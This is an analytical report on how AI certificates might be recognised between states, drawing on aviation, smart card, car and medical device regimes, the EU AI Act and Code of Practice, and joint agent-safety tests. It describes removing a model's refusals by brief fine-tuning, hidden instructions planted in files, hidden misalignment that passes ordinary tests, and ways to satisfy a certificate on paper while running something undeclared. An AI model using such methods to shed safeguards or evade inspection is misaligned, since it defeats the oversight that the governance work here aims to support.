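Ariane 5 exceeded its software's limits by accident, but attackers deliberately look for conditions that a product's designers overlooked. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, requires the developer to state what the product protects against and what it relies on in its surroundings, such as a locked room or a trustworthy administrator. The developer also specifies the target of evaluation, the exact hardware and software to be examined, which may be only part of the product on sale. A licensed laboratory tests the target with particular settings and features, called the evaluated configuration, and a national body issues the certificate.

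A buyer who switches on a feature outside the evaluated configuration can no longer rely on the certificate, even though the product's name is the same. This restriction can exclude much of what people buy a product for. In 1995, for example, Windows NT 3.5 received a security rating under an older American scheme, but only for computers not connected to a network. The operator usually has to set up the evaluated configuration by following the developer's guidance, and an authority doesn't necessarily check the result.

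Smart cards have a stricter procedure, called composite evaluation. One firm may make the chip, another the operating system and a third the payment application. The laboratory that evaluates the operating system uses a report from the chip's evaluation instead of repeating all the tests on the chip. It checks that the software follows the chip maker's security guidance, such as repeating a calculation to detect deliberate interference, and then tests the chip and software together. Because attacks improve, old results for the chip need updating before a laboratory can reuse them. If a certified product changes, the developer analyses the effect on security, and the certifier decides whether the certificate can continue or the product needs a new evaluation.

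Some thirty countries have joined the Common Criteria's recognition arrangement. The standard has seven assurance levels, but since 2014 the arrangement has generally covered only the lowest two, plus evaluations based on requirements the members developed together. Smart cards usually need higher levels, which a smaller group of European countries recognise among themselves. A state may also decline to recognise a certificate if the product will protect classified information. States have been least willing to accept each other's certificates for the deepest evaluations and the most sensitive information, which makes broad recognition of AI certificates look unlikely for military and intelligence systems.

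### Headlamps, motors and cars

Recognition works better for car parts. Under a 1958 agreement administered by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), an authority in one member country can approve a type of headlamp, tyre or brake. Other members that apply the same regulation must accept the approval. The part carries an E and a number that identifies the approving country.

A car's lighting needs its own approval, even if the headlamps are already approved. A separate regulation, No. 48, covers how lamps are installed, including their number, position and angles, and the authority that approves the vehicle checks compliance. Authorities also check that the factory keeps producing what they approved. If the design changes, they decide whether to extend the approval or require new tests. Regulation No. 156 also requires carmakers to assess whether a software update affects any approved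 characteristic of the vehicle. The United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, is not a party to the agreement behind these regulations.

A laboratory can measure a headlamp's beam on a bench and expect much the same beam on the road. How an electronic part behaves depends more on the rest of the car. ISO 26262, an industry standard on the safety of vehicle electronics, allows a firm to develop such a part before knowing which car it will go into, and calls it a "safety element out of context". The firm writes down the uses it assumes and the safety requirements that follow from them. The carmaker later compares these assumptions with the actual design. If they don't match, one of the two firms has to make a change and assess its effect. No treaty obliges a state to recognise the result.

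McDermid and colleagues found this approach difficult in practice, even for a flat electric motor. A car might have a motor for each wheel, a single motor at the back and one at each front wheel, or one or two motors driving only the rear wheels. Analysing every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car. They see a similarity between a safety element out of context and the evaluation of a general AI model. But the motor's maker could at least list the likely arrangements, and McDermid and colleagues note that frameworks for evaluating AI models largely leave out the context of use.

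### Approving a change before it happens

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device with a stated use, such as finding signs of a stroke on a scan. It assesses the AI model as part of that device and doesn't certify the model for general use. Improvements would reach hospitals slowly if the manufacturer had to apply again after every significant retraining, so a law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application. The FDA published detailed guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024.

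The plan describes the intended changes, such as retraining the model on images from new scanners, and how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model and test it. It also sets out the results the new version must achieve before release and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The manufacturer can make a change that follows the approved plan without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs one. Other countries don't have to accept the FDA's decision. The British and Canadian regulators have agreed with the FDA on principles for such plans, but each still authorises devices itself.

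This approach avoids one problem with certifying modified weights, because approval can depend on test results instead of the size of the change. But the plan still depends on the quality of its tests. The models in which Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment would have passed a test with ordinary questions. A medical device has a narrow use, so its maker has a better idea of what to test.

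### Can anyone state a language model's conditions?

EASA lets an engine maker leave the source of a non-mechanical input, such as electricity or fuel, out of the certified design if the maker can clearly specify the input's characteristics. A voltage has a permitted range, and a simple circuit can detect when it leaves that range. On Ariane 5, one comparison with 32,767 would have detected the dangerous value. A language model accepts any text, and nobody knows how to describe the set of texts that are safe for it. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, even a harmless topic, fishing, brought out bad answers. A certifier could forbid that topic once it knew of the problem, but could not list all such topics in advance. An input filter can enforce some restrictions, but it has to classify text by meaning, and it makes mistakes too.

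The model's promise is also hard to specify. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI in the safety components of industrial machines and describes a "semantic gap", the lack of a specification of which output should follow from each input. In conventional development, engineers can trace each requirement to a particular piece of hardware or software. They can't do this with an AI model, because no separable part of it produces a given behaviour. A certifier therefore can't derive *G* from the model's design and has to estimate it from tests.

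Tests of a language model support much weaker conclusions than tests of an engine. If an engine runs well at two temperatures, engineers usually have good physical reasons to expect it to run well at the temperatures in between. They can calculate how far a part may wear before it becomes dangerous. EASA calls a failure "extremely remote" if its probability is between one in ten million and one in a billion per engine flight hour. Testing alone would take about 30 million hours without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than one in ten million. Engine makers can support such figures by analysing how individual components fail. No comparable theory exists for language models, and a small change in the wording of a request can make a model comply when it had refused before.

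Weights are easier to certify than engines in one respect, because copies of a file can be identical and stay that way, while engines of the same type differ slightly and wear out. EU machinery law, as Locherer and colleagues describe it, allows an independent body to examine a sample of a product while the manufacturer ensures that the rest of its production matches. For weights, the developer can do most of this matching by comparing file fingerprints. However, identical copies share every fault, as the two units on Ariane 5 did.

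Several of these practices can be applied to language models, even though a model has no complete specification. A certificate can exclude anything it doesn't explicitly allow, as an engine's data sheet excludes thrust reversers that the maker hasn't cleared. It can also set conditions on the parts of the system that have well-defined settings, even if nobody can define safe text. An inspector with access can determine whether an agent has an internet connection, which tools it can call and whether a person must approve its payments. Some promises can also depend on other software instead of the model. If the payment software reliably rejects every transfer that lacks a person's approval, the agent can't make an unapproved payment through it, whatever the weights produce. That person can still be deceived, so this doesn't guarantee that the agent handles money safely.

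Smart card evaluations show how to describe protection against attackers when nobody can give a meaningful failure rate. Laboratories rate an attack by the time, expertise, equipment, access and knowledge of the product that it requires. Trajectory Labs' report on Fable 5.1 is already close to this kind of rating, since it stated how long its testers had tried. Such a rating for AI would go out of date as attackers improve, as results for chips do.

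A certifier can also monitor whether its assumptions still hold after approval. Locherer and colleagues give the example of a system that detects people near a machine. If it misses a person in more than a set number of frames in a row, say five, a claim in the safety argument is no longer valid, and engineers have to find out why. An operator could similarly record each time an office agent tried to use a forbidden tool. A foreign certifier could learn from this record only if the operator kept it honestly and shared it.

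## What do current AI laws attach their checks to?

The European Union's AI Act grew out of EU product safety law and, like aviation law, has separate rules for the part and the whole. The part is a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms can build into their products. The whole is an AI system, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. China instead checks the service that a company offers to the public, and most American rules apply to the company that develops the model.

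### Models and systems in the EU

Duties for a model fall on its provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. According to the European Commission, which enforces these duties, providers must document the model for regulators and for firms that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty. If a model has "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

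The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that make up training. A provider can contest this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. But under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can't use a model's safeguards to argue that it should avoid this classification. Safeguards count later, as a way to reduce the risk. Two products that share their weights, like Fable and Mythos, would therefore be classified the same way.

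None of this produces a certificate. The provider reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises models, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

The Act's nearest equivalent to a certificate, the conformity assessment, applies to systems. Before selling a high-risk system, such as one for recruitment, credit scoring or border control, its maker must show that it meets requirements on matters such as data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For most of the listed uses, makers assess their own systems. Outside bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already need outside approval.

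A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change the maker did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes the maker specified in advance don't count, much as under the FDA's change control plans. The test doesn't depend on whether the weights have changed, so adding a tool could be a substantial modification, while planned retraining might not be.

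In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. Until then, the EU enforces its rules on models, but most of its rules on high-risk systems do not apply.

Even after those dates, the system rules would not apply to the ministry's office agent, because writing letters and moving mailboxes are not high-risk uses. The rules would apply if the ministry used the agent to screen job applicants. If it used the agent exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the Act would not cover the system. That exclusion is worded for systems, so a developer that also sells the model commercially keeps its duties for the model. The weights inside a military agent may therefore have gone through an EU risk assessment that did not cover the agent.

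EU duties for a model can also apply when another company sells it as part of a system. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Japanese firm, which builds an office agent and sells it in France. Under the guidelines, the model reaches the EU market when the agent does, and the American developer becomes the model's provider. If the developer had clearly ruled out use in the EU, the Japanese firm would take on the provider's duties for the model, as well as being responsible for the agent.

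### How much retraining makes a new provider?

EU law treats successive versions of a model from the same provider as one model, even when their weights differ. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities and includes everything its provider does to it afterwards. The Commission reasons that techniques such as quantisation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. A provider could change every weight by fine-tuning and still legally have the same model. It would have to keep that model's documentation current and, if the model had systemic risk, keep assessing it.

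Someone else who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission uses computing power. If *C*₀ is the computation that went into training the original model and *C*₁ the computation used to modify it, the modifier becomes a provider when

*C*₁ > *C*₀ / 3.

Developers often keep *C*₀, the compute used to train the original model, secret. A modifier who can't find out or estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold as the limit instead, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. If the original model took far more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, this limit is much stricter than a third of *C*₀.

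By a rough calculation, ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the limit. Training a standard language model takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. Fine-tuning all the weights takes about as many operations per token, so *N* cancels out and the limit becomes a third of the original tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the limit is about 5 trillion. Guo and colleagues removed most of that model's refusals with 100 harmless examples. Even with 200 tokens per example and five passes through the data, that would be 100,000 tokens, or one 50-millionth of the limit.

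The Commission designed the one-third rule to decide which of the many firms that adapt models should take on a developer's paperwork, and it accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold. The rule would not work as a test of whether a model is still safe. It is only indicative, and the guidelines, which aren't binding, call for a case-by-case assessment. The AI Office could in principle argue that removing an advanced model's refusals changed its systemic risk significantly, however little computation it took.

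The Commission also reasons that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications above the threshold will change a model's systemic risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, though this isn't explicit in the guidelines. That is a lot to expect of a company that publishes its weights, given how quickly defences against hostile fine-tuning have failed.

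### A code for models that reaches into systems

The EU's Code of Practice gives companies one way to meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on models with systemic risk. Independent experts wrote that part for the Commission in 2025 and expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

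The chapter opens by stating that it concerns providers of models "and not AI systems". It adds that risk assessments should include the system architecture, the other software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee them. The experts who wrote it evidently thought that nobody could assess a model's risks without considering these things.

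Its glossary resolves the tension by defining "model" broadly. One model may have many versions, including ones fine-tuned for different purposes or given different tools or safeguards. In a risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced version, the same version with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. When the chapter compares two models, however, the word refers to a single version of each.

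Two versions that differ only in their tools or safeguards are two configurations of the same weights. The Code's "model" is therefore closer to the set *C* of covered configurations than to a weights file. This set covers much more than a single deployed system but much less than everything anyone could build.

Before releasing a model, a company gives the AI Office a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain the company's assumptions about how others will build the model into systems. The inquiry into Ariane 5 asked for much the same from suppliers of flight equipment. The company must also provide "the system prompt", although a model can be used with more than one.

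Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, notes that Grok 4 had one system prompt on its chat site and another for developers. Only the chat prompt included an instruction to seek a truthful, non-partisan view on certain political questions. He argues that companies must report the prompts for all their own systems, because reporting only one could mislead the AI Office about how the company limits the risks, and this seems the better reading. He also thinks the Code probably doesn't cover prompts written by other firms, because a developer can't foresee them before release. So even on his reading, the AI Office would not see the office agent's prompt.

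### Which changes require a new report?

Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, a company must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. Examples include further training, access to additional tools, more computing power when the model runs, and material changes in how others build the model into systems. Other examples are a serious incident and a better testing method that casts doubt on earlier results. If the company changes the model, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

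This fits the experimental evidence better than the one-third rule does. A new tool can trigger an update even if the weights stay the same, and a trivial prompt edit need not trigger one. But the word "material" leaves a lot to judgment. In July 2025, a software update restored instructions to Grok that nobody at xAI would have called a material change before seeing what they did.

The company also has to know that a change has happened. It must monitor the model in its own systems, but it has to describe how the model is integrated into other systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". The Code suggests collecting user feedback and watching software repositories and public forums. These methods might reveal a popular new scaffold for an open-weight model, but they would reveal nothing about an agent on a ministry's internal network.

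### Testing without the safeguards

Measure 3.5 says that after release, companies must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This second version should be one without trained refusals, if it exists. Models no riskier than an accepted one are exempt.

Appendix 3 of the Code requires that, during elicitation, testers at least match the skill of people who might misuse the model and the tools and scaffolds that ordinary users are expected to have. The company's report compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. Readers could therefore see separately what the model can do and how much the safeguards reduce the danger. The company must also leave a safety margin for abilities that testers missed,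 later improvements and people getting around the safeguards. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure, so it doesn't specify how much room to leave for better scaffolds.

How much access evaluators should get is equally unsettled. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its replies. At the middle level, they also see some of its internal numbers, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. At the highest, they can examine everything and fine-tune the model. An outside team could repeat a test like OpenAI's worst-case retraining of gpt-oss only at the highest level, though it could do part of the work at the lowest if given a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

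More access raises the risk of leaks and takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage both problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms. They also report that Apollo Research and the UK's institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

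### Safe by comparison

Under a shortcut in Appendix 2, a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions relative to a reference model that the company has already accepted. It must create no materially different way for the harm to occur. Its scores on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences. And there must be no known difference between the models' capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

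The company still evaluates such a model itself, but it doesn't need outside evaluators. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company also no longer has to report every six months.

The shortcut makes sense for capabilities. A model that is worse than its predecessor at both biology and general reasoning is probably no more useful to a bioterrorist. The shortcut makes less sense for propensities, because the score comparison doesn't cover them and the company only has to know of no relevant difference. Several of Kadadekar's compressed models lost many of their refusals without becoming more capable, which shows how this could go wrong. The appendix does require a wide safety margin where information is missing.

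The result is only as sound as the earlier judgment of the reference model, as with OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3. A reference model can qualify without having gone through the Code's own process if it was on the market before the Code was published, the company knows it well, and the company has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

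### Filed services in China

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file with the cyberspace authorities. The measures don't cover tools that a company or ministry uses only internally.

Many firms build applications on a model that another company has already filed. If an application only calls that model through the model's interface, the firm goes through a lighter registration with the local authorities and must tell users which model it uses. By the end of 2024, the national authority had listed 302 filed services, and local offices had registered 105 applications of this kind.

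The filing thus names a service, but in practice it also serves as approval of the underlying model, which other firms can build on. This avoids a lot of repeated testing, but it assumes that a model that gives acceptable answers in one service will behave acceptably in another. The experiments with documents and tools give good reason to doubt that assumption.

Under the technical requirements published in February 2024, a service couldn't pass merely by refusing more questions, as it can in many Western safety tests. It had to refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from a bank that it should refuse, and at most 5% of those from a bank that it should answer. A service that just meets both limits has a *d*′, the signal detection measure of how well it separates the two kinds of question, of about 3.3. However, most of the listed risks concern forbidden or discriminatory content, and question-and-answer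 tests reveal little about what an agent will do with a tool.

### Developers in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the same company. These companies must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The largest must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The duties fall on the model's developer, and releasing a model triggers them. A firm that builds an office agent on the model has none of these duties unless it trains a model of that size itself.

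SB 813, which California's governor signed in September 2026, began in 2025 as a plan to certify AI models and applications. Under that version, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to issue the certificates, and each body would propose its own plan for assessing the risks. Certification would help developers defend themselves in court if someone was injured. That version did not specify how far a certificate for a model should count towards certifying an application, or vice versa.

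AB 1405, signed in the same month, applies to AI auditors. Its 2025 text required them to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits under state law, and gave the public a way to report their misconduct.

Six leading technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These checks all apply to the company, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company follows its own procedures without determining how any of its models or systems behave.

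### What national institutes test together

Governments have also begun to test AI jointly through a network of national AI institutes. The network issues no certificates and uses the tests mainly to improve its methods. Its second exercise tested conversation in many languages, and its third, in 2025, tested agents. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking part of the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The office that supervises models under EU law was therefore testing models with tools and scaffolds around them.

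*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the other part, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models, one large and one smaller, worked through 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools and a simple scaffold. Some tasks were plainly criminal. Others were harmless but contained either a malicious instruction hidden in a file or a password in the text the agent was supposed to publish.

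The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the smaller one about 23%. Even the best results were below the worst category in the earlier exercise on conversation. That agrees with evidence that refusals in chat don't carry over to tool use, but the two exercises used different models and tasks. The pass rate also reflects competence as well as safety, because an agent failed a harmless task if it couldn't work the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed this way.

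Korean testers ran the larger model at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and found no significant effect on the pass rate. They also compared larger and smaller versions of two other models. The larger versions were usually safer, but one did worse on fraud, for reasons the testers couldn't establish.

The choice of judge made a larger difference. One judge model disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than the humans, partly because they sometimes passed agents that started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, which the humans counted as a failure. But people also disagreed with each other about whether some tasks were malicious. Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once and warn against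 reading much into small differences.

### The same test built twice

A later exercise comes closer to showing whether one state can rely on another's tests. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 scenarios that the institutes of Singapore and South Korea designed together. Each institute built its own environment and ran the same three models in it, ten times per scenario.

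In one scenario, an AI assistant has to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes include a private remark that the assistant's employer may sue the other company. The assistant should send that remark to colleagues but leave it out of every message to the other company. Nobody attacks the assistant or asks it to do anything wrong.

The Singaporean and Korean institutes both used a ReAct scaffold, the same list of criteria and the same judge model. Singapore mostly simulated the tools, while Korea connected some agents to live services. In both cases another model played the user, but the agent had to call it as a tool in Korea's setup and took turns with it in Singapore's.

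The table gives the percentage of runs that met every safety criterion and the percentage that met every criterion for both safety and correct work.

| Model and scenarios | Safe, Singapore's environment | Safe, Korea's environment | Safe and correct, Singapore's environment | Safe and correct, Korea's environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Singapore's six | 51.7 | 56.7 | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| B, Singapore's six | 100.0 | 98.3 | 58.3 | 35.0 |
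| C, Singapore's six | 55.0 | 47.5 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| A, Korea's six | 46.4 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| B, Korea's six | 60.0 | 52.9 | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| C, Korea's six | 36.5 | 38.0 | 19.2 | 18.3 |

Each pair of safety results agrees to within 7.5 points, a difference that chance could explain with 50 to 60 runs in each cell. The one large gap is in the quality of work. On Singapore's scenarios, model B was almost perfectly safe in both environments but completed far fewer tasks correctly in Korea's.

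The choice of scenarios mattered much more than the choice of environment. In Singapore's environment, model B was fully safe in every run of one set of six scenarios but in only 60% of the runs of the other set. A certifier who used only the first set would have judged the agent almost flawless.

Similar percentages can also be based on different amounts of evidence. When an agent never reached the risky step, such as sending the email, the judge marked the criterion as not applicable and left it out of the safety score. For model C on Korea's scenarios, the judge excluded 2.5% of the safety criteria in Singapore's environment and 19.1% in Korea's. An agent that gives up early can look safe because it never reached a step where it could leak anything.

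The agreement is encouraging for states that want to check each other's results, but the two institutes had settled the scenarios, criteria, judge and type of scaffold in advance. Gringras and Lee and colleagues found much larger differences when the type of scaffold changed.

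## Which unit should a certificate between states attach to?

Singapore and South Korea got similar safety results partly because they had agreed in advance what to test. Before two states can recognise each other's certificates, they also have to agree on what a certificate applies to. They have five main options.

Three of these units are pieces of technology: the weights alone, a release (the weights together with named safeguards), or a full configuration, such as the office agent exactly as the ministry installed it. The other two are institutions. *AI Certification* (2021) points out that certification programmes exist for the people and organisations behind AI as well as for AI systems, so a certificate could cover a developer and its procedures. It could also cover a state's regulatory system, as Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023).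 In their plan, an international organisation would certify jurisdictions and leave companies and AI projects to national regulators. Member states would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified jurisdictions.

The table compares the five units. The numbers of objects are rough guesses and include only leading models and the systems governments build on them. The last column gives the easiest way for a state to keep its certificate while running something other than what was certified.

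| Unit | What it proves | Objects to certify | When it lapses | Secrets it exposes | How to comply on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the model could do in the testers' hands | Tens | With each new version or retrained copy | The weights, or deep access to them | Run the certified file with other prompts, tools and documents |
| Release | How well the safeguards resisted the attacks tried | A few per set of weights | When the weights or filters change, often several times a year | The filters and their weak points, as well as the weights | Switch the filters off on a private copy |
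| Full configuration | How one installation behaved in tests | Thousands | With almost any edit | Prompts, documents, tools and permissions | Run a second installation and don't declare it |
| Developer | That a company follows its stated procedures | Dozens at most | At periodic audits | Internal records and staff testimony | Exempt special versions from the procedures |
| Regulatory system | That a state has rules and enforces them | Under 200 | At periodic reviews or when the law changes | The regulator's files | Exempt defence and intelligence by law |

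Units that leave few objects to certify, and whose certificates last a long time, reveal the least about the system a ministry runs. Full configurations reveal the most, but they are also the most numerous, change most often and expose the most secrets.

### What would inspectors have to see?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives three requirements for testing another state's model. The tested model must be the one in use, both sides must be able to keep their secrets, and the test must measure what it is supposed to measure.

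For a certificate on the weights, the first two requirements look achievable. The developer wants to hide the weights, and the testers want to hide their questions, because a developer who knew them could train the model to pass. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip, could keep both secret. The two sides would approve a program in advance. The chip would run only that program, then compute a fingerprint of the weights and code and sign it with a private key. If the ministry's chip later signed the same fingerprint, an inspector could conclude that the ministry was running the tested model.

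Scher and Thiergart estimated that this was one to four years away. Nvidia's version then worked on only one chip at a time, and they doubted that existing chips could withstand a hostile state with physical access to them.

The third requirement is harder to meet. A claim that a model cannot do something is convincing only if skilled testers have retrained the model and tried different approaches as they learned more. Inside a protected chip, each new piece of code would need the other side's approval. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors in a data centre trusted by both sides may work better for such tests. This would require no new chips, but the two rivals would have to agree on the data centre and the inspectors.

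A fingerprint identifies the weights but not the configuration running them. It also doesn't show whether a change to the weights was small or large, so Scher and Thiergart discuss audit trails, which are secure logs of every change to a model. These could show that a copy differs from the tested version by only a few changes. Such a log would help with compressed copies but would be less useful after fine-tuning, since Guo and colleagues needed only a few harmless examples to remove a model's refusals.

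For a release, inspectors also have to know about every running copy of the model and confirm that its filters are on. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a few closely monitored data centres, which would rule out a ministry's private copy. A trusted data centre could rerun a sample of past requests to check that the filters give the declared results. But it would need the requests themselves, which a ministry may consider more sensitive than anything about the filters.

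For full configurations, the main difficulty is finding them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two jobs. Inspectors first check that the declared uses of AI chips are what their owner claims, by identifying the models, data and code and testing them. They also have to check that no undeclared uses exist. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence that could serve both purposes:

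- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The first three layers need substantial research before they can resist a determined state. The other three are available sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

These layers are for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, such as training a leading model or serving it to the public. Many open-weight models can run on a single eight-chip server, so a ministry's second, undeclared agent would be far too small for the technical layers to find. A whistleblower might reveal it, but B would probably regard as a spy any official who described a classified agent to a rival.

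Developers are easier to inspect with today's methods. Scher and Thiergart point out that whistleblowers and interviews can help verify even loosely defined safety commitments, while technical methods can often check only narrow claims. An engineer can tell an inspector whether her company really tests its models before release, but she won't know which tools a foreign ministry has connected to its copy of the model.

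Certifying B's regulatory system avoids the problem of A's lack of access, because B's regulator has legal powers over the ministry and can employ inspectors with the necessary security clearance. A then only has to judge whether the regulator is competent and independent, much as aviation authorities do when they rely on each other's work.

But the regulator may have no authority over the systems that worry A most. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security because civilian AI laws frequently exempt them and states often govern them through unpublished rules, which an outsider can't distinguish from having no rules. Trager and colleagues limited their proposal to civilian AI, and the import ban that would enforce it would have little effect on an internal government agent that produces nothing for export.

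### A certificate in layers

States could attach each finding in a certificate to the unit for which there is evidence, instead of choosing a single unit for the whole certificate, because some findings carry over to other systems much better than others. The following design combines ideas from several sources, none of which proposes the whole design.

The first layer contains capability findings about the weights. If testers have shown that the model can do something dangerous, that finding does not expire. If they failed to make it do something, the certificate gives the date, the budget and the methods they used, including whether they first removed the model's refusals. A negative finding expires after a fixed period, because better scaffolds keep appearing.

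The second layer contains behaviour findings. Each finding covers a listed configuration and gives the scenarios, the number of runs, the judge and the failure rate, so that another state's testers can repeat the work. Scher and Thiergart advise against relying on current evaluations to verify that a model follows agreed rules of behaviour, because the tests can't assess what a model is inclined to do and a developer may corrupt them. A behaviour finding therefore records what happened in a test, and a state takes a risk if it treats the finding as a guarantee.

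The third layer lists the conditions under which those findings hold and names someone to check each one. Each condition should be a setting an inspector can verify, such as whether an agent can access the internet. A condition that staff will use the agent responsibly would be useless, because nobody could tell when they had broken it.

The fourth layer lists the changes that require retesting, as the EU's Code does for developers' reports. The list could include retraining, a new adapter, a different scaffold, a tool that can affect something new, a new class of documents, a weaker safeguard and a serious incident. Each change would reopen only the findings it could affect. A new tool would invalidate a behaviour finding about the office agent but not the findings about the weights. A much better elicitation method would reopen the negative capability findings even if B had changed nothing.

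B might be unwilling to show A its system prompt or list of tools. It could instead send A a cryptographic commitment. For each part of the configuration *d*, B would choose a long random string *s* and calculate

*k* = *H*(*s*, *d*),

where *H* is a hash function, and send only *k* to A. A can't work out *d* from *k*, and the random string prevents A from guessing a short prompt and checking the guess. If the prompt changes, B sends a new *k*, so A learns that the prompt is different but not what it contains. In a later inspection, B shows *s* and *d* to an inspector whom both states trust, and the inspector recalculates *k*. B can't substitute a more innocent prompt at that stage, because finding one that produces the same *k* is practically impossible.

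This would work for prompts, tool definitions and scaffold code. It wouldn't suit a document collection that grows every day, so B would have to commit to a rule about what the collection may contain. A commitment also doesn't prove that B is running what it declared. A would need either secure chips or unannounced inspections to establish that.

### One model, two states

Suppose states A and B both recognise a certificate for one model, and a ministry in B runs its own copy as an office agent. Over the next year, the ministry makes three changes. How much A can still rely on the certificate depends on whether A accepted it as covering the weights or the deployed system.

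In the spring, the ministry connects the agent to a collection of classified reports. A certificate on the weights remains valid, as do its findings about what the model can do, but the reports may now supply any specialist knowledge that testers found it lacked. A certificate on the release remains valid too, although nobody has tested the filters on text like this. A certificate on the configuration lapses, and A's testers would need access to the reports to renew it in full. The two states could agree to substitute a collection of invented reports. Tests with these could show whether the agent tends to leak secrets, but not what it does with the real reports.

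The developer's certificate doesn't change, and the developer may not know about the collection. If A relies on B's regulatory system, A can at least expect someone competent to have looked at the new arrangement, but only if B's regulator is allowed to inspect classified work. Otherwise the certificate gives A no assurance about the agent.

In the summer, the ministry adds one tool that searches other ministries' databases and another that runs commands on the network. The certificate on the weights is still valid and may now be useful as a warning. If A learns about the tools, and testers had found that the model could break into a well-defended network, A has good reason to worry about an agent that can run commands. The filters in the certified release may still be on, but a filter that checks written replies may not catch a harmful command. Under the layered certificate, B would have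 to report the new tools, and the earlier behaviour findings would lapse.

In the autumn, the ministry switches to a government version of the model that refuses fewer requests. Companies have already made such versions. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Gov Models for U.S. National Security Customers* introduced models for American agencies that work with classified information. Anthropic wrote that these models refuse less when handling classified material and had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. A reader of the announcement can't tell how much of the difference comes from the weights, the instructions or the filters. OpenAI's ChatGPT Gov, announced in January 2025, is a different kind of government version. Agencies can run it in their own Microsoft cloud, where they manage its security themselves.

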